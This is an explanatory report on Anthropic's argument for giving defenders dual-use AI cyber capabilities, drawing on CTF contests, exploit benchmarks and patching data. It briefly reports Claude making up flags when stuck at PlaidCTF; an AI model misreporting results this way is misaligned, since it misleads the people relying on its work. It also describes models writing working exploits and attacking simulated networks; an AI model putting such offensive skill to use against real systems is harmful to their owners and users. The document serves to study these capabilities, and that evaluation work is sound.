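# Anthropic's position on dual-use AI cyber capabilities and investing in defenders

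## What Anthropic argues, and the 2025 tests behind it

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that develops Claude, a family of large language models. These models can write text and code and, with the right software around them, operate a computer. Claude can find security flaws in software, and it can also help people break into computers. Security specialists call skills like these dual-use. Anthropic argues that capable AI will have these skills whether or not anyone aims for them, so developers should make them available to defenders early. It uses "defenders" to mean security teams in companies and governments, security researchers, and the people who maintain widely used open-source software.

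The company has kept to this argument but changed how it acts on it. In 2025 it trained a model that anyone could use to be better at defensive security work. Since April 2026 it has kept its strongest cyber models for vetted users. Much of the evidence on both sides of that change comes from the Frontier Red Team, the Anthropic group that tests Claude for dangerous capabilities and publishes the results. (In security, a red team is the group that plays the attacker.)

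A vulnerability is a flaw that could let someone break a piece of software's security. For example, an online pharmacy might let customers look up their past orders without checking whose order it is showing, because a programmer forgot to add that check. An exploit is a working method or program that uses the flaw, say to collect strangers' prescriptions. A patch is a change to the code that fixes the flaw, in this case by adding the missing check. In a capture-the-flag competition, or CTF, organisers deliberately build software with flaws like this one and hide a string of characters, the flag, where only someone who breaks in can read it. Teams submit the flag to prove that they solved the puzzle.

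The thief and the pharmacy's own security staff both have to start by noticing the missing check. Much of Anthropic's argument is based on that overlap.

### The argument

Anthropic set out its policy in *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025), which it published in October of that year. It does not number its premises there, but the reasoning needs four of them:

1. AI is now useful for real attack and real defence.
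2. The same skills serve both, and they grow as models improve in general.
3. Defenders who get these skills early gain more from them than attackers do in the long run.
4. Developers can keep misuse low enough in the meantime.

The conclusion is that developers should invest in defenders.

For premise 1, Anthropic wrote that its earlier tests had found models to be of little use for advanced security work, but that this had changed over the past year or so. It pointed to a US government contest in which AI systems searched millions of lines of code for flaws, to rival AI companies finding new vulnerabilities in real software, and to criminals and spies it had caught using Claude.

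Premise 2 rests on how Claude acquired its abilities. Anthropic wrote that Claude's skill at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in CTF puzzles was a by-product of building a generally useful assistant. If that is right, a company that builds a good programming assistant will also make it passable at hacking, even if the company declines to work on security. Anthropic's researchers also deliberately trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 to find and patch vulnerabilities, while avoiding work that clearly favours attackers, such as writing malware. That choice makes sense only if the overlap between attack and defence has limits.

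Premise 3 has the least support in the 2025 document, which urges developers not to "cede the cyber advantage" to attackers but doesn't explain why defenders should come out ahead. Six months later, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) offered an explanation in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They compare language models with fuzzing, automated testing that feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see which ones make it crash. People once feared that fuzzing would mostly help attackers. It did help them, but it is now a standard part of how defenders secure open-source software. Carlini and colleagues expect the same of language models "eventually", though they say attackers could have the advantage in the short term if AI companies release models carelessly.

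On premise 4, Anthropic promised in 2025 to keep detecting and stopping malicious users. One of its methods is to summarise what a whole organisation is doing with Claude, whereas a filter judges one request at a time. A request to test a network for weaknesses can look the same from a hired tester as from a thief, and the pattern over many requests is more informative.

Anthropic nonetheless called empowering defenders the "most scalable solution", ahead of catching attackers. It did not explain why, but presumably it is because a developer can ban attackers only from its own service, one account at a time, while a patch protects everyone who installs it. The company also conceded that better tools for defenders are only part of the answer, and that new software needs to be secure by design.

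The conclusion needs all four premises. If AI were of no practical use in security, there would be no urgency. If developers could cleanly separate defensive skill from offensive skill, they could release only the defensive part. If attackers gained more from the tools than defenders, or if misuse got out of control before the benefits arrived, spreading the capability would do net harm. Anthropic also sells the product it recommends, which is a reason to look for independent evidence where it exists. The rest of this section covers premise 1, and the next three sections test premises 2 to 4.

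### The warning of March 2025

Anthropic had been warning about models' cyber capabilities for some months before it published the policy. In *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (March 2025), it wrote that models were approaching undergraduate-level skill in cybersecurity and in some cases exceeding it. In less than a year, Claude had gone from solving under a quarter of a set of high-school CTF puzzles to solving nearly all of them. The team wrote extra puzzles to make sure Claude had not just seen the answers in its training data. On Cybench, a harder public collection of CTF puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about a third within five attempts, up from about 5% for Anthropic's best model a year earlier.

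In the same tests, Claude struggled to find flaws in finished programs without their source code and to navigate a network. With researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, the team built simulated networks of about 50 machines, and no model could carry out an attack on them unaided. When the researchers gave the models purpose-built software tools, Claude and others reproduced an attack much like a known theft of personal data from a credit reporting agency. Anthropic judged that current models did not yet pose substantially higher risks to national security.

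### Seven competitions

Test scores of this kind are hard to interpret without human results for comparison, so during 2025 the Frontier Red Team entered Claude in contests designed mainly for humans. Keane Lucas, a team member and former US Air Force cyber officer, told Axios that the effort began on a whim (*Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers*, 2025). Lucas was in a hotel when the student contest PicoCTF opened, and pasted the first puzzle into Claude's ordinary chat window. Lucas presented the results that August at DEF CON, a large hacker conference, and Anthropic published them the same day in *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025).

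| Contest | Date (2025) | Format | Claude's result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Western Regional Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, qualifier | 8 February | Eight hours defending a network against live attackers | 10th of 28 teams |
| PicoCTF | 7–17 March | CTF aimed at high-school students, with puzzles from beginner to expert level | 297th of 10,460 teams; solved 32 of 41 puzzles |
| Hack The Box AI vs Human CTF | 14–16 March | CTF for AI agents and human enthusiasts | 30th of 161 teams, 4th of 8 AI teams; solved 19 of 20 puzzles |
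| Western Regional Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, regional | From 28 March | Sixteen hours of live defence over two days | 6th of 9 teams |
| PlaidCTF | 4 April | Expert-level CTF | Solved no puzzles |
| DEF CON CTF qualifier | 12–14 April | Expert-level CTF; the best teams go on to the DEF CON final | Solved no puzzles |
| Airbnb | 24–26 June | Invitation-only CTF for about 180 teams from technology companies | 4th after an hour with 13 of 30 puzzles; 39th at the end with 15 |

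Anthropic summed this up by saying that Claude often placed in the top 25% of competitors. By its own figures, Claude did so in three of the seven contests (PicoCTF, Hack The Box and Airbnb), all of which were puzzle contests. Claude did not reach the top third in either of the defence contests.

The percentages also depend on which teams are counted. Claude placed in the top 3% of all teams that signed up for PicoCTF, but nearly 4,000 of those teams solved nothing, and it placed in the top 5% of teams that solved at least one challenge. For the Hack The Box event, *Skill or Shortcut* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports 403 human teams, while Anthropic reports 161 teams in all.

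Claude's most striking strength was speed. Lucas, who was moving house, started Claude 32 minutes after the Hack The Box contest opened and left it to work alone. Anthropic calculated that if Claude had started on time, it would have come 22nd overall and first among the AI teams. It kept pace with the fastest human team for about the first 17 minutes of work, partly because several copies of Claude were working on different puzzles at once. The comparison is therefore between a handful of people and as many copies as Anthropic chose to start. That is fair for some purposes, since an attacker or a defender can add copies far more easily than they can hire experts, but it is a weaker measure of how quickly Claude solves any one puzzle.

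In the Airbnb contest, Claude started fast but then slowed, solving 13 puzzles in the first hour and two more in the following two days. Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, reports a similar result from a Hack The Box contest that November between AI-assisted and human-only teams. The best AI-assisted teams worked three to four times faster, but one human-only team solved all 36 puzzles, while the best AI-assisted team solved 32.

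Tools also made a large difference. In PicoCTF, Claude progressed most slowly while a researcher was copying puzzles into the chat window by hand. It did far better once it could use Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with standard security programs. In the February defence contest, the researchers mistakenly gave Claude an outdated version of its command tool, which held it back. A poor score in these contests may therefore reflect a poor set-up, so the results are better read as a minimum for what the model could do.

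Claude's worst failures came on long tasks. A two-day contest produces far more text than fits in a language model's context window, the limited amount it can take in at once. The researchers had Claude write a summary whenever the window was nearly full and continue from it, which mostly worked. But one server played an animated aquarium at login, which a person could have stopped with a keystroke. The drawings of fish filled the window, the automatic summary described fish, and the next copy of Claude had no record that it was supposed to be logging on. In a qualifying round, Claude stopped defending its network and produced pages of mock philosophy about the nature of security. Lucas (2025), in *Claude--Climbing a CTF Scoreboard Near You*, the summary of the DEF CON talk, adds that Claude made up flags when it was stuck at PlaidCTF. The security firm Pattern Labs tested the newer Claude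 4 models with Anthropic that summer. *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025) reports clear progress, but the models still had trouble following a long plan when something unexpected interfered.

### How much the contests say about real attack and defence

CTF puzzles suit language models unusually well. *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), by the security consultancy Include Security, compares them with penetration testing, in which a client pays for a simulated attack to learn its own weaknesses. A CTF puzzle usually involves a small program with one planted route to one flag, and the contest confirms a right answer at once. A penetration tester may face millions of lines of code with no fixed goal, must judge whether an apparent flaw matters to the client's business, and can do real damage by straying into the wrong system. Models can also learn from the many published solutions to old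 puzzles. The three good results in the table are therefore solid evidence that Claude could handle simple, well-defined security tasks in 2025, but weaker evidence about whole operations.

Claude solved no challenges at PlaidCTF or the DEF CON qualifier, which shows the upper limit of its ability at the time, though about 70% of the teams at PlaidCTF also solved none. As late as April 2026, Include Security wrote that AI still could not solve most challenges at that level by itself.

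The collegiate defence contests come closer to real work, because human attackers adapt to what the defenders do, but Claude had easier conditions than the students. The attackers went after it less aggressively in the qualifier, and in the regional only the student teams had to protect physical equipment such as security cameras. Finishing sixth of nine with these advantages is a modest result, though Anthropic reported that Claude kept its services running through some attacks that hit the human teams harder.

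Live defence has clearly remained harder for Claude than puzzles in later contests. *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals* (qweary, 2026), an account by one of the attackers, reports that a team of 30 to 40 Claude agents came fifth of nine at the same regional contest in March 2026, again without the physical devices. At the national contest a month later, an all-Claude team of up to 32 agents finished seventh of eleven against student teams of eight, according to The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026). These ranks understate the progress, because by then the attackers were using Claude too.

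The best early evidence that AI helps defenders comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that the US defence research agency DARPA ran and Anthropic cited in its policy. Teams built automated systems around language models, including Claude, to find and patch flaws in open-source code. DARPA reports that in the August 2025 final, the systems found 86% of the flaws the organisers had planted, up from 37% a year earlier, and patched 68% of the flaws they found, up from 25%. The average cost was about $152 per task. Skilled engineers had spent two years on the systems, and planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, but the teams also found some previously unknown flaws.

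Anthropic concluded in August 2025 that the results of the seven competitions pointed to "starker challenges for defenders, at least in the near term". It reasoned that AI could already automate the simpler kinds of attack, and that an attacker needs to succeed only once while a defender has to succeed every time. Logan Graham, who leads the Frontier Red Team, told Axios, "You need to start getting models to do the ..." In its October policy, Anthropic proposed to correct an imbalance that it expected to favour attackers, which is more cautious than claiming that AI already helped defenders more.

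The puzzle results of 2025 are well out of date. At PicoCTF 2026 the top fifty teams all solved every puzzle, and Kearns and colleagues, who work for the organisers, think AI assistance is the most plausible main cause. Carlini and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview "mostly saturates" the benchmarks Anthropic had used to track its earlier models. In December, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest simulated network the UK's AI Security Institute had built, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*.

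## Can defensive skill be trained without offensive skill?

Anthropic's second premise is that the same skills serve attack and defence, and that these skills grow as models improve in general. Testing this premise requires separating the tasks of finding, exploiting and patching a flaw. In the pharmacy example, the thief has to find and exploit the flaw, while the staff have to find and patch it. A developer that wanted to help only the staff could therefore try to train a model only to find and patch flaws.

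Anthropic tried this in 2025. It has since tried suppressing a model's cyber skills during training, and leaving cyber training out altogether.

### Sonnet 4.5 and defensive training

The defensive training for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, covered finding and patching flaws as well as looking for weaknesses in simulated computer systems, a basic form of penetration testing. It did not cover advanced exploitation.

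Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of the CTF puzzles in Cybench with ten attempts at each, compared with 35.9% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 from that February. With one attempt at each, it solved more than Claude Opus 4.1, a more expensive model two months older, did with ten. In CyberGym, a model gets a rough description of a known flaw in a real open-source program and has to produce an input that triggers it. Sonnet 4.5 did this for 28.9% of the flaws with a limit of $2 per flaw, and for 66.7% with thirty attempts, which cost about $45 per flaw.

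Sonnet 4.5 did less well at patching. Only 15% of its patches for flaws from CyberGym were equivalent to the ones human programmers had written. Claude graded the patches, and a flaw often has more than one correct fix, so the true success rate could be higher. Anthropic considers patching flaws harder than finding them, because a patch has to remove the flaw and leave everything else working as before.

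It is hard to tell from these scores whether only defensive skill improved. CTF puzzles often end with the solver breaking into something, so a higher Cybench score partly measures attack skill. CyberGym involves triggering known flaws, which both attackers and defenders do. Anthropic published no separate exploitation score with these results.

General progress in AI models also makes the effect of the defensive training hard to isolate, because Claude's Cybench score was already rising fast before that training. A clean test would compare two copies of one model, one with the defensive training and one without, on exploiting vulnerabilities as well as finding and patching them. Anthropic has not published such a comparison.

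Some customers who tried Sonnet 4.5 early also valued it for offensive work. The chief scientist of CrowdStrike, a large security company, praised it for inventing attack scenarios that the company could study to improve its defences.

### What thirty attempts can find

Anthropic also tested whether Sonnet 4.5 could find flaws that nobody had reported. On a single attempt, it found a new flaw in 5% of cases, compared with about 2% for Claude Sonnet 4. With thirty attempts, it found new flaws in over 33% of projects.

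If each of thirty attempts had an independent 5% chance of success, all thirty would fail in about 21% of projects (0.95^30). At least one would succeed in the other 79%, more than twice the rate Anthropic reported.

The most likely reason for the shortfall is that some projects are harder for Claude than others. Suppose Claude had a 15% chance per attempt of finding something in a third of the projects and no chance in the rest. It would still average 5% on one attempt, but after thirty attempts it would have found something in about 99% of that third (1 − 0.85^30) and nothing elsewhere, or about 33% overall. The real numbers are surely less tidy, and the comparison is rough if Anthropic's "cases" and "projects" are different units. But it suggests that repeated attempts soon find most of what a given model can find, and that finding something in the remaining projects takes a better model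 or a different method.

Attempts can also overlap. When Carlini and colleagues searched for flaws with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, they told each copy of the model to concentrate on a different file, because otherwise many copies would have reported the same flaw. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

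Attackers and defenders both benefit when attempts are easy to repeat. An attacker can try many projects and target whichever one has a flaw they can exploit. A maintainer who makes the same thirty attempts first has a good chance of finding the flaw the attacker would have found, though a project may contain several flaws and the attacker needs only one.

### The jump in exploitation

Early in 2026, it still seemed that a model could be good at finding vulnerabilities without being good at exploiting them. In March, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 was "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". The model had found many flaws in the Firefox web browser, but when researchers asked it to turn them into working exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

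Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview and got 181 working exploits, plus 29 attempts that gained partial control. They saw the same pattern in a test on about a thousand open-source projects. Milder crashes roughly doubled, from at most 275 with Opus 4.6 to 595 with Mythos Preview, and complete takeovers of a program rose from none to ten.

The Firefox result is less dramatic than it first appears. The researchers gave the model Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part that runs code from web pages, without the browser's sandbox, a barrier that stops a break-in from spreading to the rest of the computer. A real attacker would have needed a way through that too. (In a separate case, Mythos Preview did combine four flaws to get out of a browser's sandbox.)

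Most of the successes also depended on two flaws. *Firefox 147*, a summary of Anthropic's results, reports that Mythos Preview's rate of full exploits was only 4.4% once the testers removed the two easiest flaws. The rate was 70.8% with all the flaws available, according to R&D World. The model could choose which flaw to build on, so its high score shows that it could reliably exploit the best one available, which is all many attackers need. The score is much weaker evidence that Mythos Preview could exploit any flaw it was given.

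Two harder tests address that question, and both show the jump. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results from ExploitGym, in which a model must exploit a specified flaw and gets no credit for using another. With two hours per flaw, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of 898 and Opus 4.6 on 15. The testers switched off some standard protections for ExploitGym but left them on for ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Every model could trigger the flaws it was given. Mythos Preview used 21 of them to take full control of the engine, which no other model did when run with the same supporting software. Anthropic ran its own models in both tests, and the academics who created ExploitBench checked the results.

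Anthropic says that it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to exploit vulnerabilities. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which they say also made the model better at patching. If so, developers can't rely on leaving exploitation out of the training, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, to keep a model from learning it. Outsiders can't check the claim because Anthropic doesn't publish its training data.

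*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence and reached different conclusions about exploiting vulnerabilities and finding them. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. Epoch AI called this clearly a large improvement.

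It was less clear that Mythos Preview was better at finding vulnerabilities. Reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 major organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, just after Anthropic had begun giving selected defenders access to the model. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free usage, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much usage. The security start-up AISLE reported that even small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a known flaw is easier than finding it. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better at finding problems than the AI tools the project had used before.

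Models therefore seem to have improved gradually at finding vulnerabilities, over several generations, while the ability to exploit them arrived more suddenly. The gap between the two skills is real, but a developer can't count on it lasting.

### Models with less cyber training

A week after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public. In the launch announcement, it said it had experimented during training with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning to lower them while leaving its other skills alone. It didn't describe the methods or say how well they worked. Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks, but it was also less capable in general, so the difference alone is little evidence that the methods worked. Opus 4.7 certainly kept some exploitation skill. In a test on smart contracts, programs that hold and move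 digital money, Cheng and colleagues found that it was the only model besides Mythos Preview that could steal from one particular contract.

Claude Opus 5, which followed in July 2026, provides better evidence. Anthropic wrote in the model's *System Card* (2026), the report that accompanies a release, that it had not deliberately trained Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks. It had used much the same wording about Claude Sonnet 5, a cheaper model that it described as not optimised for cyber work.

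The table compares Opus 5 with its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and with two of the restricted Mythos models. The Mythos 5.1 figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. The OSS-Fuzz test is named after a Google project that continuously fuzzes open-source software. Models get about 830 starting points in that software, with no hints about where the flaws are, and score for anything from a crash to a complete takeover.

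| Test | Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Mythos 5 (June) | Opus 5 (July) | Mythos 5.1 (September) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OSS-Fuzz: found a flaw | 38.5% of targets | 80.0% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | 0 | 13 | 4 | 17 |
| Firefox: working exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 221 | 131 | 245 |
| ExploitBench: full exploits in 410 runs | 2 | 132 | 99 | 222 |

On OSS-Fuzz, Opus 5 found flaws as often as Mythos 5 but completed less than a third as many exploits, which looks like what a cautious developer would want from a model it releases. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic presented this gap as a deliberate result of avoiding training on offensive tasks.

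That explanation may be wrong. Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 all found flaws in about 79% or 80% of the targets, although Mythos 5.1 was much better at everything else in the table. The test may not have contained any more flaws that these models could find, in which case their similar scores would not reveal differences in their ability to find flaws. Four exploits against thirteen is also a small sample, and the gap was narrower on ExploitBench.

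According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview learned to write exploits without explicit training. If so, the lack of such training can't by itself explain why Opus 5 was worse at it. Either Anthropic gave Mythos 5 cyber training that Mythos Preview never had, or Opus 5 was worse for some other reason, perhaps because it was a somewhat weaker model overall. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes it as coming close to Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, at half the price.

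The comparison with Opus 4.8 is more informative. Over two months, working Firefox exploits rose from 22 to 131 and full ExploitBench exploits from 2 to 99, even though the later model had no deliberate cyber training. This is the best support for the second half of Anthropic's premise, that general progress also improves attack skills.

Writing exploits is also only part of an attack. The UK's AI Security Institute tested early versions of Opus 5 on simulated company networks and found it about as capable as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. On one network, Opus 5 completed the whole attack in eight of ten attempts. The networks had common weaknesses, such as outdated software and reused passwords, which may be why Opus 5 did just as well despite being worse at writing new exploits. They had no active defenders, and the institute judged only that Opus 5 could attack small, weakly protected networks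 once inside.

Opus 5's lag didn't last, whatever its cause. Claude Opus 5.5 came out two months after Opus 5, in September 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, it matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test the company reported. Avoiding cyber training may still delay cyber capabilities, but the results so far suggest a delay of months at most.

### Whether finding flaws is enough for defenders

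If a developer could offer a model that stayed excellent at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them, the model's usefulness would depend on the kind of flaw.

Defensive skill alone would be enough to find many errors in how a program handles memory. These errors can make the program crash, and standard tools can confirm that the crash comes from a real flaw. Opus 4.6 could barely write an exploit, but it found 112 flaws that Anthropic reported to Firefox's developers, and all of them were real.

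The pharmacy's missing check is different because it doesn't cause a crash. The obvious way to prove the flaw exists is to log in as one customer and retrieve another customer's order, which is already a simple exploit. A model that couldn't do this, or refused to, could only report a suspected flaw for somebody else to check.

Ranking flaws is harder still without exploits. As Cheng and colleagues point out, showing that a flaw can be triggered doesn't show that an attacker could do any harm with it. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, that Anthropic's researchers thought would be difficult to exploit. A maintainer with hundreds of reports would want to know which flaws are hard to exploit. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity, and it attributed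 the fewer false alarms partly to the model's skill at writing exploits. Two companies with early access, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, also noted that the model could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, which helped them decide which minor flaws to fix.

Penetration testers need exploitation skills most, because their job is to show how far an attacker could get. A model without those skills would be much more useful to a programmer checking new code than to a professional security team.

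Patching comes closest to being a purely defensive skill, but there is much less public evidence about it. Only one of the roughly fifteen benchmarks in Epoch AI's index is explicitly about defence, and it tests writing rules to detect attacks. Even a patch can help an attacker, because it shows where the flaw was. ExploitBench, for example, gives models the patch as part of the instructions for building the exploit.

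Anthropic's current practice suggests that it doesn't expect training to separate defensive skill from offensive skill in its strongest models. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. The public version has the same exploitation skill as the restricted version, and Anthropic depends on filters to keep most users from accessing it.

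## Does giving defenders the tools first help them more than attackers?

If training can't separate attack skill from defence skill, a developer can still choose who gets a strong model first. Anthropic's third premise is that, in the long run, defenders who get the model early gain more from it than attackers do.

### The fuzzing analogy

Carlini and colleagues give two reasons to think that giving defenders the tools first helps them more than attackers. First, they write that most security tools have helped defenders more than attackers, and fuzzing is their main example. Second, they argue that developers can run a model on new code before releasing it and fix flaws before attackers can exploit them. They still warn that the transition "may be tumultuous".

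The argument about timing is the stronger one. A developer has the source code, knows what the program is supposed to do, and can look for flaws first. But a clean result only means that one model found nothing, and an attacker with the next model may still find a way in. Mozilla fixed flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox, and two versions later, in Firefox 150, it found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities while testing Mythos Preview.

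The comparison with fuzzing is weaker because a fuzzer only finds crashes. A skilled researcher then has to work out whether a crash is exploitable and write the exploit, which has typically taken days or weeks. That delay protected people who were slow to install updates. Mythos Preview can do both jobs. Carlini and colleagues gave it the public identifier of a known flaw and the patch that fixed it, and it wrote working exploits without human help. One took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Users therefore have less time to install a patch before attackers can use it to write an exploit.

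An attacker needs only one machine that still has the flaw, while a defender has to update all of them. How much this matters depends on where the software runs. The pharmacy's website runs on the pharmacy's own servers, so once the staff add the missing check, every customer is safe from that flaw. Other companies build FFmpeg into their own products, so a fix reaches those products' users only after each company releases its own update.

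Attackers may also find it easier to automate their work. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the US think tank IAPS, argues that attackers have stronger incentives to automate and face fewer barriers. A hospital has to make sure an update won't break its equipment, whereas a thief usually loses little if an attempt fails. Fuzzing shows that defenders can end up ahead with a tool that attackers also use, but it is weak evidence of how long that takes when the tool also writes exploits.

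### What Anthropic has put into defence

Anthropic began with a model that anyone could use, Claude Opus 4.6. In February 2026 it reported that the model had found more than 500 flaws in open-source software, and it introduced Claude Code Security, a tool that scans a customer's code and suggests patches.

In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) names twelve, including Anthropic itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

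In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members from more than 15 countries and industries such as power, water and healthcare. In August, the company made Mythos 5's cyber skills available through Claude Security, its code-scanning product, and through security companies' products. It also set up a fund of $35 million in Claude usage credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

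The Cyber Mission followed in October. One part offers Claude models, engineers and threat research to companies that protect power grids, water systems and transport networks. *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026) lists eleven founding partners, mostly consultancies, security companies and equipment makers. The other part, OSS Scanner, scans open-source projects for free and sends the results to maintainers who have signed up.

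Of the roughly $139 million in these announcements, $4 million was cash and the rest was credit for using Claude. Anthropic also pays outside security firms to check what its models find. Even so, most of the announced money pays for more AI work, while the main shortage has been people to check and fix the flaws.

### From finding a flaw to fixing it

Finding flaws has become cheap, as the OpenBSD runs showed, but fixing them has been slow. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found.

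By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to the company's first progress update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). The update does not say how many the partners had fixed in total.

The public record is fuller for the open-source software that Anthropic itself scans. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals on its *coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

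| Stage | Total on 2 November 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Claude found a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside firms checked it | 6,376 |
| Outside firms confirmed it was real | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| Maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a patch | 629 |
| Users installed the patch | No public figure |

The stages overlap, because 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without an outside check. But the table shows bottlenecks in both checking and patching. Outside firms had checked about 17% of the possible flaws, and maintainers had patched about 12% of those reported to them. Anthropic also says it knows of many confirmed flaws it hasn't yet had the capacity to report. Until it reports them, an attacker could find the same flaws while the maintainers know nothing about them.

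In May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported, or 14%. Anthropic expected many more patches soon, because it was still early in the 90 days it normally allows before publishing a flaw. Five months later, maintainers clearly hadn't caught up. The overall share patched was no higher, though the two percentages aren't strictly comparable because the later one includes minor flaws and Anthropic kept sending new reports.

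VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is more pessimistic. VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, counted 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of findings, up by only 15 since September. Anthropic's dashboard showed fixes rising from 421 to 629 over roughly the same period. But Claude found nearly 12,000 more possible flaws in that time, far exceeding the number of new fixes by either count.

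Organisations that scan their own code have generally done better. Mozilla could fix its 271 flaws itself. In Claude Security's first three weeks, customers used Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

Even defenders who own the code can struggle to fix it quickly, though. ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026) reports that Microsoft struggled to keep up with the weaknesses Mythos Preview had found, and describes a May meeting of dozens of its engineers and managers as the company raced to fix them.

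Maintainers also have to decide which flaws to fix first, and the model's ratings are only a rough guide. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 reported flaws in open-source software that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They confirmed 91% as real but only 62% as high or critical.

A released patch protects only the people who install it, and Anthropic's dashboard doesn't track installation. The gap between patches released and patches installed is likely to be widest in the systems the Cyber Mission is meant to protect. Constantin notes that operators of industrial systems often can't take them offline to install patches, so known flaws can stay unpatched for years. Anthropic wrote that critical infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix".

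These totals don't measure whether attackers now succeed less often, which is what the premise is about. VulnCheck attributed 442 entries in CVE, the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities, to Anthropic, and knew of attackers exploiting only two. Defenders may have fixed the others in time, or attackers may never have wanted to use them. In *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission*, Anthropic (2026) conceded that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

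### How long the head start lasts

Slow patching matters more the sooner attackers get tools like the defenders', and Anthropic never expected that to take years. In June 2026 it forecast that many other AI companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse.

OpenAI was already close behind. In May it had introduced a version of GPT-5.5 for cybersecurity research (SiliconANGLE, 2026), though this doesn't prove that it matched Mythos Preview. By December, OpenAI's newer models had beaten the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, so at least one rival had almost certainly caught up by the early end of Anthropic's forecast. Like Anthropic, OpenAI runs a programme that gives defenders access to its models, so a rival catching up doesn't necessarily help attackers.

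Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, so its developer can't ban users or keep filters in place. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity.

A seven-month head start from the announcement of Mythos Preview in April would have ended in early November, when maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws reported to them. The head start may be somewhat longer. Mythos Preview was unusually good at writing exploits for its time, so open-weight models may take longer to match it than to match a typical leading model.

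Seven months is enough for a company like Mozilla, which can fix its own code and send the update straight to its users. It is tight for open-source software under the usual rules, which allow maintainers about 90 days to write a patch and users about 45 days to install it. Those four and a half months begin only when the maintainer gets the report. Seven months is far too short for a water utility that can rarely shut down its equipment.

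Each new restricted model may give defenders another head start. This helps them find flaws before attackers do, but it also adds to the backlog of flaws waiting for a patch.

### What critics object to

Some critics object that early access favours large firms. Most of Glasswing's named launch partners were among the world's biggest technology companies. TechInformed points out that many small businesses have no staff dedicated to managing security risks.

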